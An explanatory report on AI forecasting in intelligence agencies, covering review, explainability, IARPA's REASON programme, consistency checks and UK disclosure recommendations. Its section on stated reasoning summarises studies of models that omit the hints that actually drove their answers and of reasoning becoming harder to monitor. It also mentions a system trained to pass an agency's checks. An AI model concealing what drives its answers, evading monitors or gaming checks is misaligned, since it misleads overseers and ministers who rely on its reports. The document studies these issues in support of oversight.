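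Some items on Pfaff's list are more convincing than the general claim. Consensus among agencies is an agreement between people who will have to defend it, and a model can draft the compromise but can't commit an agency to it. Human dissent also matters, because a named analyst who disagrees can brief the minister and has something to lose by being wrong.

### Whether review is now the bottleneck

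Others close to the agencies worry more about delay. The Cipher Brief observes that an analyst may get an AI's findings in seconds, then wait hours or days for other agencies to coordinate, for someone to validate the sources and for managers to approve the product. Policymakers often decide before then. On this view, faster analysis achieves little unless review also changes, and new money is best spent on redesigning review. Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that without changes to its processes, the intelligence community could become obsolete before it notices.

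The complaint has merit, because a correct warning is useless if it arrives after the decision. In the invented example, review also delayed 19 sound reports in a month, and one of those might have mattered more than the six bad ones it stopped.

*Emergent Intelligence* (2025) suggests replacing the traditional sequence of collection, analysis and dissemination with a system that does all three at the same time. This would remove most of the waiting, but it would also remove the point when a person normally checks an assessment, because readers would be using it while the system was still writing it.

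The Cipher Brief replies in the same article that faster information makes trusted judgement and validation more valuable, so agencies should redesign their standards deliberately and not drop them. Agencies could begin by saving time on some of the four checks. Software can confirm in seconds that a cited report exists, and a form can settle most questions about release in advance. Reviewers would then have more time for the reasoning, where haste does most harm. They could also give full attention to the drafts going to policymakers. If 200 of the 1,000 drafts are for senior readers and the other 800 stay with analysts who know they are unchecked, the original team can give the 200 half an hour each.

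The Cipher Brief describes a scenario in which an ambassador with 30 minutes before a meeting questions an AI system about the threat and receives a validated assessment. No one could properly check the sources and reasoning of a new assessment in that time. But a system could answer quickly from judgements that a person had approved that morning and mark anything newer as unreviewed, so the ambassador would know which parts to treat with caution.

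## Whether people can still explain AI forecasts as systems improve

An ambassador who receives an approved assessment may still ask why the agency believes it. An analyst who wrote the assessment can answer. But if an AI system estimated the 20% chance that the minister's government will fall, whether the agency can answer depends on what it counts as an explanation and whether anyone there understands the forecast well enough to give one.

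### What an explanation can show

People call a forecast "explainable" when they can trace its sources, read the reasoning given for it, or describe how the model computed it. A system may support one of these well and another badly.

| Kind of explanation | What it shows about the 20% | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing sources | The cables and articles the system read | Whether they affected the number |
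| Stating the reasoning | An argument from the evidence to the conclusion | Whether that argument produced the number |
| Describing the computation | What inside the model raised or lowered the number | Whether a person can make sense of it |

A model's stated reasoning can differ from its computation even on a simple sum. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave the correct answer, 95. When the researchers asked the model for its method, its reply described the school method of carrying the one, which sounded sensible but did not match the computation they had traced.

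Intelligence agencies have mostly relied on human-based explainability, which means that a person understands the judgement and can defend it under questioning. Balakrishnan and colleagues count this as a benefit of present methods, because people can easily explain their assessments and everyone can see who is accountable. But people work slowly and can read only so many sources. An AI system removes those limits by reading what the analyst has no time to read, which makes the result harder for the analyst to explain.

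### The argument that human-based explainability will fail

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person can validate a judgement only by understanding why it is likely to be right.
2. As AI systems improve, they will weigh more evidence than a person can follow.
3. Reviewers will therefore end up approving forecasts because the accompanying story sounds plausible.

People can reasonably trust a forecasting system with a good record even if they can't explain its forecasts. Most people who rely on a weather forecast could not explain the simulation behind it, and they are right to rely on it because meteorologists have scored such forecasts for decades. Defending a single judgement, however, does require understanding it. A minister usually asks about one judgement, such as whether a 20% estimate takes account of yesterday's resignation or what would move it to 50%, and someone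 has to understand that particular forecast to answer.

A summary of an AI forecast can be accurate in every detail and still fail to explain the number. Suppose the base rate for a government falling is 5%, and a system finds 200 independent signs of trouble, each of which raises the odds by 1%. Together they multiply the odds by about 7.3 and raise the probability to 28%. Removing any one sign lowers the forecast by only 0.2 percentage points, and a summary that lists four of the signs would justify a forecast of only 5.2%.

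In many political forecasts, though, a person can follow nearly everything that matters, as when a government has a majority of one and a coalition member has promised to vote against it. An agency can find out which kind of forecast it has by deleting evidence and running the system again. If the forecast falls from 20% to 6% without the three main reports, a short explanation is enough. If no small group of reports makes much difference, the accurate explanation is that many weak signs point the same way. An analyst can report that but would struggle to defend each sign. The second premise is therefore true of some questions, but nobody seems to have measured how many.

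### Whether the stated reasoning is faithful

The conclusion would matter less if a system's explanation reliably described how it reached its forecast. Researchers can test this without looking inside the model by adding something to the prompt that changes the answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) asked models the same multiple-choice questions on academic subjects with and without a hint pointing to one of the answers, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so a faithful account of the model's reasoning would have mentioned it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

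Both models had lower faithfulness rates on the harder of the two question sets, with a relative drop of 44% for Claude and 32% for R1. Training a model to solve difficult problems made its reasoning more faithful at first, but the rate then levelled off at 28% on the easier set and 20% on the harder one.

An old assessment in an agency's files could act as a hint in the same way. The system might take its 20% forecast from that assessment, then write a page explaining the forecast by coalition arithmetic.

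In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They asked models whether X is greater than Y and, separately, whether Y is greater than X. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. This kind of pattern appeared in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini, a small model, but in only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. More capable models did much better, which counts against the idea that explanations must get worse as systems improve. However, Claude usually left planted hints out of its explanations, so its low rate here does not show that its reasoning is faithful in general.

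Whether a model's written reasoning shows how it reached an answer seems to depend partly on the difficulty of the task. A model can follow a hint without writing any reasoning, but it may need to write out the steps of a long calculation to complete it. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) found that models had great trouble hiding their intentions when a task required written reasoning. A forecast that depends on a chain of searches and calculations may therefore be easier to monitor than one the model could have guessed immediately. This could change as models become able to do more reasoning without writing it down. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

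Xu and colleagues warn that forecasting agents can reach conclusions that their own earlier steps do not support, and that this is particularly hard to detect before the outcome is known. Learning the outcome would help only partly, because an accuracy score does not show whether the reasoning was right. If an agent forecasts that a government will fall because its coalition splits, and the government falls because the army intervenes, the forecast is still scored as correct.

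Rerunning the system gives more direct evidence. Suppose the main reason given in a draft for the 20% is the defence minister's resignation. The agency could run the system 30 times with the reports of the resignation and 30 times without them. If single runs typically vary by 6 points, a difference of about 3 points between the two averages would be hard to attribute to chance. If the averages are nearly the same, the resignation probably did not produce the number, despite the draft's explanation. The agency would have to remove every report that implies the resignation, because a single article about the minister's successor would reveal it.

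### People's explanations are unreliable too

One reply is that analysts cannot see how their own minds work either. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right and 12% chose the pair on the far left. The shoppers explained their choices by the quality of the stockings, and nobody mentioned the position.

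This reply weakens the argument a good deal. If unfaithful explanations made validation impossible, nobody could validate human analysis either. The model is easier to audit in one respect, because an auditor can remove a resignation from its evidence and rerun the forecast 30 times, which is impossible with an analyst who already knows about the resignation.

A sound argument can justify a judgement even if the person or system presenting it reached that judgement some other way. An analyst who checks an AI's argument and finds it convincing can therefore adopt it and defend it as their own. This works well for a conclusion such as "the government is weaker than it was in May", but badly for a probability such as 20%, because the same argument would fit 12% or 35% about equally well. The choice between those numbers depends on the process that produced them, so a reader has to trust either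 that process or its track record.

### Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

Even an unfaithful explanation would be useful to a reviewer if it exposed bad forecasts. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* Participants judged the sentiment of reviews or answered questions from a law school admission test, with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. People who saw explanations did no better overall than those who saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

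*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which people looked for the exit from a maze with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. In difficult mazes, explanations that made the suggested route easy to check reduced overreliance. Following a marked path to see whether it hits a wall takes much less effort than solving the maze.

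The two results are compatible if an explanation helps mainly when it makes the answer easier to check. A citation does this for a factual claim, because the analyst can read the cited cable. An argument for a 20% chance is more like the explanations for the law school questions, because reading it does not make it easy to see whether the answer is wrong.

Sources may also be safer than model-written explanations for checking factual claims. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) had 80 online workers judge whether claims were true, using either a language model's explanations or passages retrieved from Wikipedia. The two groups were about equally accurate, and people worked faster with the explanations, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Asking the model to argue both for and against each claim reduced this overreliance,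 but it didn't make people clearly more accurate than those using the retrieved passages.

None of these participants was an intelligence analyst. An expert might find faults in an argument that an online worker would miss, but would probably still miss many of them when reviewing six drafts an hour.

### REASON, an AI that comments on the analyst's argument

One way to keep people able to explain an assessment is to have them write it and have the AI criticise it. IARPA designed its REASON (Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online) programme on this principle. IARPA's *REASON* compares the planned tool to an automatic grammar checker, but for evidence and reasoning, and says the tool will not replace analysts or write complete reports.

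According to HSToday, the REASON programme defines evidence as information that supports or opposes a judgement, and reasoning as the stated justification for it. Reasoning is weak if it contains logical flaws or does not support the judgement. A REASON system has to find relevant evidence missing from an analyst's draft, identify strengths and weaknesses in the draft's argument, and turn these findings into comments the analyst can use.

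According to IARPA's answers to prospective bidders, *REASONBAA Amendment2 QandA*, a system may offer up to eight items of evidence for each draft, in order of importance, and up to eight strengths and weaknesses in total. It searches a collection that includes at least 25 years of output from at least 20 major news outlets. In the earlier example of a coalition partner who has just accepted a ministry, the system might find old articles showing that the same leader twice took a ministry and then walked out.

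The tests give credit only for evidence already in the collection. One bidder offered a system that could also identify missing evidence that would strengthen a claim if collectors could find it. IARPA replied that answers may cite only items in the collection. This rule makes scoring easier, but it leaves out advice that analysts could pass on to collectors.

An independent team tests the systems on about 25 problems at a time. To score the evidence, it searches the collection by hand, adds any better items that the competing systems have found, and compares each system's list with the best possible one. Systems earn less credit for repeating a point. Each phase ends with a "Final Exam" in which people, working individually, write reports with the tool running inside a word processor. Raters then score the finished reports on sourcing, uncertainty, assumptions, alternatives, logic and accuracy.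 Scoring the finished reports is the most useful part of the design, because a tool could produce excellent comments that analysts ignore or misunderstand.

The raters still have to recognise good reasoning. When bidders asked how a system should tell real strengths from apparent ones, IARPA answered that being persuasive or well written is not the same as being well reasoned. An experiment in *DREAM* (2026) shows how easily an automated grader can confuse them. For each of ten complex queries, the researchers generated a sound report and an equally fluent one with flawed reasoning. An existing grader scored the flawed reports only about 9% lower on average, and it scored several of them above the sound versions. The researchers' own grader scored them about 40% lower. Ten queries is a small sample and the researchers built the better grader themselves, but the existing grader's results should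 still concern any agency that wants an AI to check drafts for logic.

Human raters might do better, but this also needs testing. The six criteria come from Directive 203, and *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* examines whether the directive can be used to measure the quality of reasoning. The paper starts with artificial problems that contain all the information needed to solve them, which gives a standard for checking the ratings. Real assessments rarely have such a standard, so a tool could raise analysts' scores without improving their conclusions.

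REASON would also provide rare evidence from classified work. The test team retrains the systems on secret data and sends developers, even those with clearances, only an unclassified summary of the results. Each system has to run entirely inside the test environment, so IARPA allows open models but not calls to outside services such as ChatGPT. The results may therefore be of little use for judging the strongest commercial models.

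IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) illustrates the need for the programme with Curveball, the source who fabricated reports of mobile biological weapons facilities in Iraq. The example supports the programme less than it seems to, because analysts in that case discounted or ignored contrary evidence. A tool that found such evidence would have helped only if they had given it more weight, though a comment on the page might have made it harder to ignore.

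IARPA said that there was no guarantee REASON would succeed. According to DefenseScoop's *IARPA to develop novel AI that automatically generates tips*, several teams would work in parallel through two phases, of 24 and 18 months. Proposals were due in May 2023, so if the programme started late that year, it would end in about mid-2027. REASON is a well-designed test, but in February 2026 IARPA's page on it still listed no selected teams or results. REASON also deals with the argument in a report and does not produce forecasts, so even if it succeeded, people would still need a way to explain a probability that an AI had calculated.

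### Delivering the reasoning along with the assessment

A proposal in The Cipher Brief, by people who build intelligence programmes, goes further and would replace the finished document with a searchable log. Analysts would enter each judgement as structured data when they make it. An entry might record a source's reliability, a claim's credibility and weight, and its links to other events. Nobody could revise an entry afterwards, so the agency could later score the analyst's original judgement.

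A simple record for the minister's question could contain three estimates: a 25% chance that the coalition partner leaves, a 65% chance that the government falls if the partner leaves, and a 5% chance that it falls if the partner stays. Together they give a forecast of 0.25 × 0.65 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 20%. If the system calculates its answer this way, the explanation is faithful at that level, because the three numbers produce the 20%. The minister can also see that the forecast would rise to 65% if the partner left. But the record doesn't include the source of the 25%, and if a language model supplied it, it is still unclear whether an explanation of that number would be faithful.

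Mandel and Barnes had scored 2,013 intelligence forecasts by 2017, so The Cipher Brief is wrong to claim that such records would make accuracy measurable for the first time in history. The writers concede that the structure alone does not make analysts more accurate. Their narrower claim, that it lets an agency trace a mistake to a particular weight or relationship, is more convincing.

If the partner leaves and the government survives, the agency can score the 25% and the 65%, but not the 5%, which applied only if the partner stayed. The agency would need many similar records before it could say, for example, that its analysts overrate the danger of walkouts.

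Limiting a forecast to a few entries might also make it less accurate. A system that had found 200 weak signs would have to drop most of them or produce a record too long for anyone to read. An agency could run the system with and without the limit and compare the scores to see how much accuracy it gives up for an explanation. If the difference is small, the simpler forecast is probably the better one to send to a minister.

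### Checking whether forecasts fit together

Even if nobody can follow a system's reasoning, an agency can still check whether the system's forecasts are consistent with one another. Suppose the system gives a 40% chance that a government will fall, a 25% chance that it will fall and the army will intervene, and a 25% chance that it will fall without the army intervening. The last two forecasts cover every way the government could fall, so they should add up to 40%. They add up to 50%, so at least one of the three forecasts must be wrong.

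*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures such errors by the profit a trader could make from them. In this example, a trader could sell a $1 contract on each of the two parts for $0.25 apiece and buy one on A for $0.40, which leaves $0.10. The trader keeps that $0.10 whether or not the government falls, because the trader collects $1 and pays out $1 if it falls, and nobody pays anything if it survives.

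The researchers built a system that automatically generates related questions, puts them to language models and measures how inconsistent the answers are. They also scored the models on questions with known outcomes. Models with more consistent forecasts tended to have better Brier scores, so an agency could use the checks to compare systems before outcomes are known. However, this correlation is between models and does not show that a particular consistent forecast is accurate.

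Strong systems can fail these tests. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr found that a chess engine far better than any person sometimes gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. They also found that GPT-4 predicted sporting records that got worse in later years and then better again, although a record can only stay the same or improve. Reviewers can spot such errors without playing chess better than the engine or knowing future records, which makes the checks attractive for systems that forecast better than their reviewers.

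A serious weakness of these checks is that a system can be consistently wrong. Forecasts of 40% for A and 20% for each of its two parts pass the test, but so do forecasts of 4% and 2%. If every answer relies on the same false report about the army, the answers may all be consistent with each other. A failed check also doesn't show which number to change. An agency could reconcile the earlier inconsistent forecasts either by raising A to 50% or by cutting each part to 20%.

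A developer could also train a system to pass the agency's checks. If the agency always used the same few, the system could learn to fit its answers to them without forecasting any better. The agency should therefore write new related questions for each assessment and ask them in separate sessions, so that the system cannot see its earlier answers.

### How long a track record takes for rare events

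If an agency has compared a system's forecasts with what happened on hundreds of similar questions and found them well calibrated, it can rely on a 20% forecast without knowing how the system reached it. This is harder to do for the events ministers most want warning of, because they are rare and there are few past cases to check.

Suppose a system gives each of 40 independent events a 5% chance when the true chance is 10%. The agency would expect two events if the forecasts were right, but the true expected number is four. There is still a 22% chance that two or fewer will occur, which would make the system's record look accurate or even too cautious, although it understates the danger by half.

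The agency would need about 170 independent cases to have an 80% chance of detecting this error with a standard statistical test. If it asked about 20 countries every six months, it would need more than four years to collect them, and by then it would probably have replaced the system several times. The cases also would not be independent, because uprisings can spread between neighbouring countries, as they did in the Arab Spring. Forecasts for 20 countries may therefore provide much less information than 20 independent cases.

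Average scores can also hide errors that matter to decision-makers. Forecasting 5% when the true chance is 10% adds only 0.0025 to the expected Brier score, on the 0-to-1 scale, which would hardly show on a leaderboard. But a minister deciding whether to evacuate an embassy would care a great deal that the risk was twice as high as forecast. An agency can shorten the wait for outcomes by also testing the system on past events, but then it has to prevent the system from knowing how they ended.

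### Which questions each substitute suits

The two substitutes work on different questions, and only the track record can show that a system's probabilities are right on average.

| Question | Consistency checks | Track record |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates or weekly counts of attacks | Catch some errors immediately | Works well, since outcomes are frequent |
| Whether governments in many countries will fall within six months | Useful while outcomes are pending | Works slowly, if the cases are similar enough |
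| A coup in a country that has not had one for decades | Can reject a forecast but not confirm it | Too few outcomes |
| A ceasefire if the United States imposes sanctions | Compare the answer with related forecasts | No score if the sanctions never come |

For routine questions with frequent outcomes, an agency can reasonably do without a person who understands each forecast, as long as it keeps scoring the system and notices when conditions change. If a currency peg collapses, for example, the system's record on that exchange rate comes from conditions that no longer hold.

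Consistency checks are most valuable on conditional questions. If the system gives a ceasefire a 40% chance with sanctions and a 30% chance without them, its overall forecast must be between 30% and 40%, however likely sanctions are. If the overall forecast were 20%, at least one of the three forecasts would have to be wrong, even if nobody ever learned which.

Even if the coup forecast passed every available check, that would not show that 5% is a better estimate than 10%. An analyst can defend the reasons for concern and say what would change the assessment, but neither a track record nor a person's understanding supports the exact figure. The agency should give it a low confidence rating, and a minister would be wise to plan for 10% if the precautions are cheap.

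## What UK decision makers are told about AI in an assessment

A minister can allow for weaknesses in an AI forecast only if the assessment mentions them. CETaS studied what senior readers need to know at the request of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation (JIO), which writes assessments for the prime minister and the National Security Council. Its report, *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), covers any intelligence that comes wholly or partly from machine learning, including language models.

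### What senior officials asked for

Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers spoke to 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials in interviews and focus groups. They also ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to a simulated threat to an election. The officials received assessments based on invented outputs from a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories.

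The officials examined the AI's findings much more closely than they normally would other intelligence. They were all uncomfortable with models that nobody could interpret, and wanted corroboration from sources a person could follow. They trusted AI more to identify an event than to work out its cause. They would have used its output to start an investigation, but would not have taken high-stakes action based on it alone.

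A few participants asked how the system had performed before, how its developers had trained it and who had evaluated it. They led the discussion, parts of which excluded less technical participants. Another participant said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision". Yet an interviewee thought a report should not require any skill or interpretation from its reader.

The exercise is useful evidence of what officials ask for, but weaker evidence of how they would act, because the case was invented, the officials knew that researchers were watching, and no comparison group received the same assessment without AI. The exercise also tested a classifier, so it is unclear how the officials would have treated a forecast.

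### How AI adds to the uncertainty

Intelligence is uncertain even without AI, because sources may be wrong, incomplete or deceptive. Hughes and colleagues argue that AI can add to this uncertainty. A model may have learned from skewed data and be too opaque for an analyst to see the effect. Its performance can also decline as the world changes and no longer matches its training data. They cite research that found such a decline in 91% of cases, so an error rate measured last year may be lower than the current one.

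Errors can also build up when one model's output becomes another's input. Suppose one model translates an intercept, a second summarises the translation and a third uses the summary in a forecast. If each keeps the crucial fact 95% of the time, and their failures are independent, the fact reaches the forecast only about 86% of the time. A model can influence collection too. If it predicts unrest in the capital, collectors may watch the capital more closely and find more signs of unrest there, which then raise the probability the model gives to unrest.

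Checking every output by hand could use up the time that AI saves. But leaving AI out is also a problem, because analysts cannot read everything themselves and British standards require comprehensive coverage. Hughes and colleagues therefore support using AI, but not basing a strategic decision solely on a system that cannot be interpreted.

They propose simplifying the technical information in stages. An analyst would first reduce a model's error measures to two, accuracy and past consistency, then combine these into one rating of "statistical confidence". That rating would help determine the verbal probability and confidence statement that the minister reads.

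A single rating could hide the figure the minister needs. Suppose a model screens 10,000 social media accounts, 200 of which belong to a foreign influence campaign. It correctly flags 180 but also flags 490 innocent accounts. It has classified 95% of the accounts correctly, yet only 27% of those it flagged belong to the campaign. A minister who wants to announce the number of hostile accounts needs the 27%. Under the proposal, readers could also confuse likelihood with confidence, because a poor record makes a forecast less trustworthy but doesn't make the event less likely.

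### The six recommendations

| Recommendation | Who would carry it out | What people would receive |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on describing AI's limitations and when to mention its use | The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) | Standard terms and a threshold for disclosure |
| Layers of detail | Assessment bodies | Plain language for every reader, with technical detail on request |
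| A review of analysts' training needs | UK Intelligence Assessment Academy | Suitable training in using and challenging models |
| Training for decision makers and their staff | No specific body | The basics of AI and how agencies test it |
| Short, optional briefings before high-stakes decisions | JIO and National Security Secretariat | Key limitations, and time to consider confidence ratings |
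| Accreditation of AI systems | PHIA and technical authorities | Minimum standards for robustness, security, transparency and recording bias |

The threshold for disclosing AI use matters most in what a minister reads. Hughes and colleagues do not want analysts to label every use of AI, since mentioning a minor one could distract the reader. Their participants generally thought a final product would rarely need more than a statement that AI had contributed. The analyst would still be responsible for taking the model's error rates into account.

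Offering further detail on request works for readers who know what to ask. The official who felt unable to decide might not have known which annex to request, and might also have skipped an optional briefing. Any limitation that could change the decision therefore belongs in the main text.

The training for decision makers aims to build their trust, which is a questionable goal. A minister who trusts a poor system needs to trust it less, and Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a basic briefing could make the minister trust it more. Hughes and colleagues expect officials to want less assurance as AI becomes familiar, and say that briefings may eventually become unnecessary. But Ellison warns that familiarity with digital technology may make people less critical of AI, so a fall in demand for briefings wouldn't show that officials no longer needed them.

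### What the government has adopted

The UK government responded on the day of publication with *AI will be key to future national security decision making*, in which Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, promised to "carefully consider" the findings but did not commit to any of the recommendations. PHIA does not appear to have published the proposed guidance since. It may have issued some privately, because Hughes and colleagues mention that the intelligence agencies already had detailed internal policies on AI.

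The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook*, which follows a framework from January 2024, sets out ten principles. The Government Analysis Function's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) guidance, best practice and standards* directs analysts to them. The Playbook is for civil servants in general and does not deal specifically with intelligence. In the United States, a December 2024 standard on open-source material requires intelligence analysts to cite AI, according to Pangea Research.

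Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) oversees the JIO. The ISC's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) describes INDEX, a platform the JIO was developing in 2022/23 that would use machine learning to help analysts find relevant material. The report covers the JIO only up to March 2024, just before the CETaS study appeared, so it can't show whether the JIO acted on the study.

They do suggest why progress might be slow. The JIO ended 2023/24 with 116 staff and produced 235 assessments, briefs and shorter papers that year. It moved analysts between teams to cope with crises, which held back its organisational development. An agency can easily postpone writing guidance on AI in a crisis. The committee has also had trouble with oversight, as its staff allocation has been cut by over 40% since 2013, though the government has agreed to increase it.

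### The same assessment in two versions

Suppose the minister again asks whether a government will fall within six months. An invented assessment that leaves out AI's contribution might read:

> We judge that the government is unlikely to fall before 31 March. It has a majority of four, and the junior coalition partner has publicly promised to stay. However, the partner has privately opened talks with the opposition. Our confidence is Moderate.

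A version that disclosed it might read:

> We judge that the government is unlikely to fall before 31 March (about 30%). Our confidence is Moderate. Our language model put the chance at 15%, and our crowd of forecasters, who had not seen the model's forecast, put it at 20%. Our estimate is higher because a source with a good record reports that the junior partner has opened talks with the opposition. Neither the model nor the crowd had this report, and without it our estimate would be about 20%. Of 60 similar events to which the model had given a chance of 10% to 20%, nine happened. The model also searched press and parliamentary records for us, and analysts found errors in six of the 200 summaries they checked.

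The minister now knows how much the forecast depends on one source. Suppose a precaution costs £2 million and would save £10 million if the government fell. It is worth buying if the chance of a fall is above 20%. At 30%, the expected saving is £3 million. Without the source's report, the chance would be 20% and the minister would only break even. At the model's 15%, the minister would lose money on average. The minister can ask the agency to test the source before spending anything. The first version mentions the talks but doesn't show that the decision depends on them.

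The second version also lets the minister ask how far the model and the crowd relied on the same news, and whether the model's record is long enough to trust. An annex could explain that nine events out of 60 is consistent with a true rate of about 8% to 26%. After several such assessments, the minister could ask whether the analysts had made the forecasts more accurate by departing from the model.

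The extra detail takes longer to read, and giving percentages departs from the British preference for expressing probability in words. A busy reader could stop after the second paragraph and still have the most useful part. A bare note that "AI contributed to this assessment" would give the minister little to act on. It could also lead the minister to distrust the 30%, even though the concern behind it came from a human source.

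### Whether readers discount AI or defer to it

One objection to disclosure is that readers will reject sound work because AI contributed to it. The close scrutiny in the tabletop exercise gives this objection some support. Hughes and colleagues also say that a well-publicised failure of one AI system could lead a decision maker to disregard another.

The opposite worry is that decision makers will defer to the machine. One interviewee thought that detail about a tool might lead them to give it more weight and discard other sources. An early AI warning of an attack might also keep a minister alarmed after analysts had concluded the risk was lower. Pfaff adds that a model's confident language can make it hard to judge whether it understands the subject.

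Leaving out the AI's role would not prevent much of this. If a model drafted the text, its fluent prose would impress the reader whether or not it was labelled, and the reader would credit it with an analyst's judgement. Disclosure adds a risk mainly when it shows the reader the model's number first. The second version above reduces that risk by starting with the analyst's judgement.

The earlier experiments on advice found both heavy reliance on AI and reluctance to use an algorithm, but their participants were making their own estimates rather than reading a finished assessment.

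Researchers could test disclosure directly by giving officials the same assessments with and without it, including some in which the AI had made a serious mistake. Disclosure would be working if it reduced reliance on the faulty assessments more than on the sound ones. If it cut the share of officials who accepted a faulty assessment from 60% to 40%, researchers would need almost 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

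Disclosure can also be justified regardless of how readers react to it. The Butler Review of British intelligence on Iraqi weapons found that key judgements did not properly reflect the limits of their evidence. Ministers answer for decisions based on an assessment, so they should know about any limit that could overturn it.

Officials also disagree about how much to disclose. In the Government Analysis Function blog post *How AI will reshape government analysis*, James Ancell, a Cabinet Office foresight analyst, wants colleagues to say when and how they use AI, even for proofreading, so that they can learn from one another and catch errors. Hughes and colleagues want to spare senior readers such details. Both are possible if analysts record every use internally and tell the minister only about the uses that matter. The UK government already expects analysts to record their sources clearly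 enough for an audit.

As a practical test, the AI's contribution matters if an error in it would change the judgement. Ellison's distinction between work that AI has sped up and work that it has generated is not enough to identify these cases. Translation is work that AI has sped up, but a mistake in translating the one intercept about the coalition talks could change the whole assessment.

### When the minister asks the AI directly

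Ancell describes three possible futures for government analysts over about five years, and expects the outcome to be a mix of them. In "Human Guardrails", AI produces the findings and analysts verify everything before it reaches a decision maker. It is clear who is responsible for validation, as long as there are enough analysts to check the findings rather than just approve them.

In "Self-Service", ministers query AI systems themselves, while analysts mostly build and maintain the tools. Ancell mentions a news report of a British minister using AI for policy advice, so a simple form of this may already exist outside intelligence. One CETaS interviewee imagined a system that would select and summarise intelligence to suit a particular reader's interests.

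No analyst would then check the answer before the minister read it, unless the system held it back for review. The accreditation scheme that Hughes and colleagues propose would become the main safeguard, but it would approve a system for a type of problem rather than approve each answer. The minister would have to notice a bad answer, despite having less time than an analyst and possibly preferring one result.

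An adviser could distort a forecast by asking a system the same question several times and choosing the answer they prefer. If the system's answers average 20% but typically vary by 6 percentage points, an adviser who asked five times and kept the lowest answer would get about 13% on average. A tool for ministers should therefore average several runs before showing a number, and log every question so that analysts can check a sample of the answers later.

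When a minister consults AI privately, colleagues also have no chance to challenge the answer. The Chilcot Inquiry into the Iraq war stressed collective debate before major decisions. The government could let ministers explore questions freely with AI but require the JIO to review any AI answer before it went into a paper for the National Security Council. That would protect the other ministers, though the one who asked might already have made up their mind.

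In "Prediction Engines", AI forecasts the outcomes of policies, and analysts help ministers interpret the forecasts and understand human factors the AI may have missed. Validation would then depend heavily on comparing past forecasts with what happened, which is possible only for the policies ministers choose.

The scorekeepers would need to be independent of both the developers and the ministers who use the system, because either group could benefit from a flattering record. They would also have to tell ministers which forecasts had never been tested. An analyst could give this warning when presenting a forecast, but a minister who used the system directly would need to see it beside the number.
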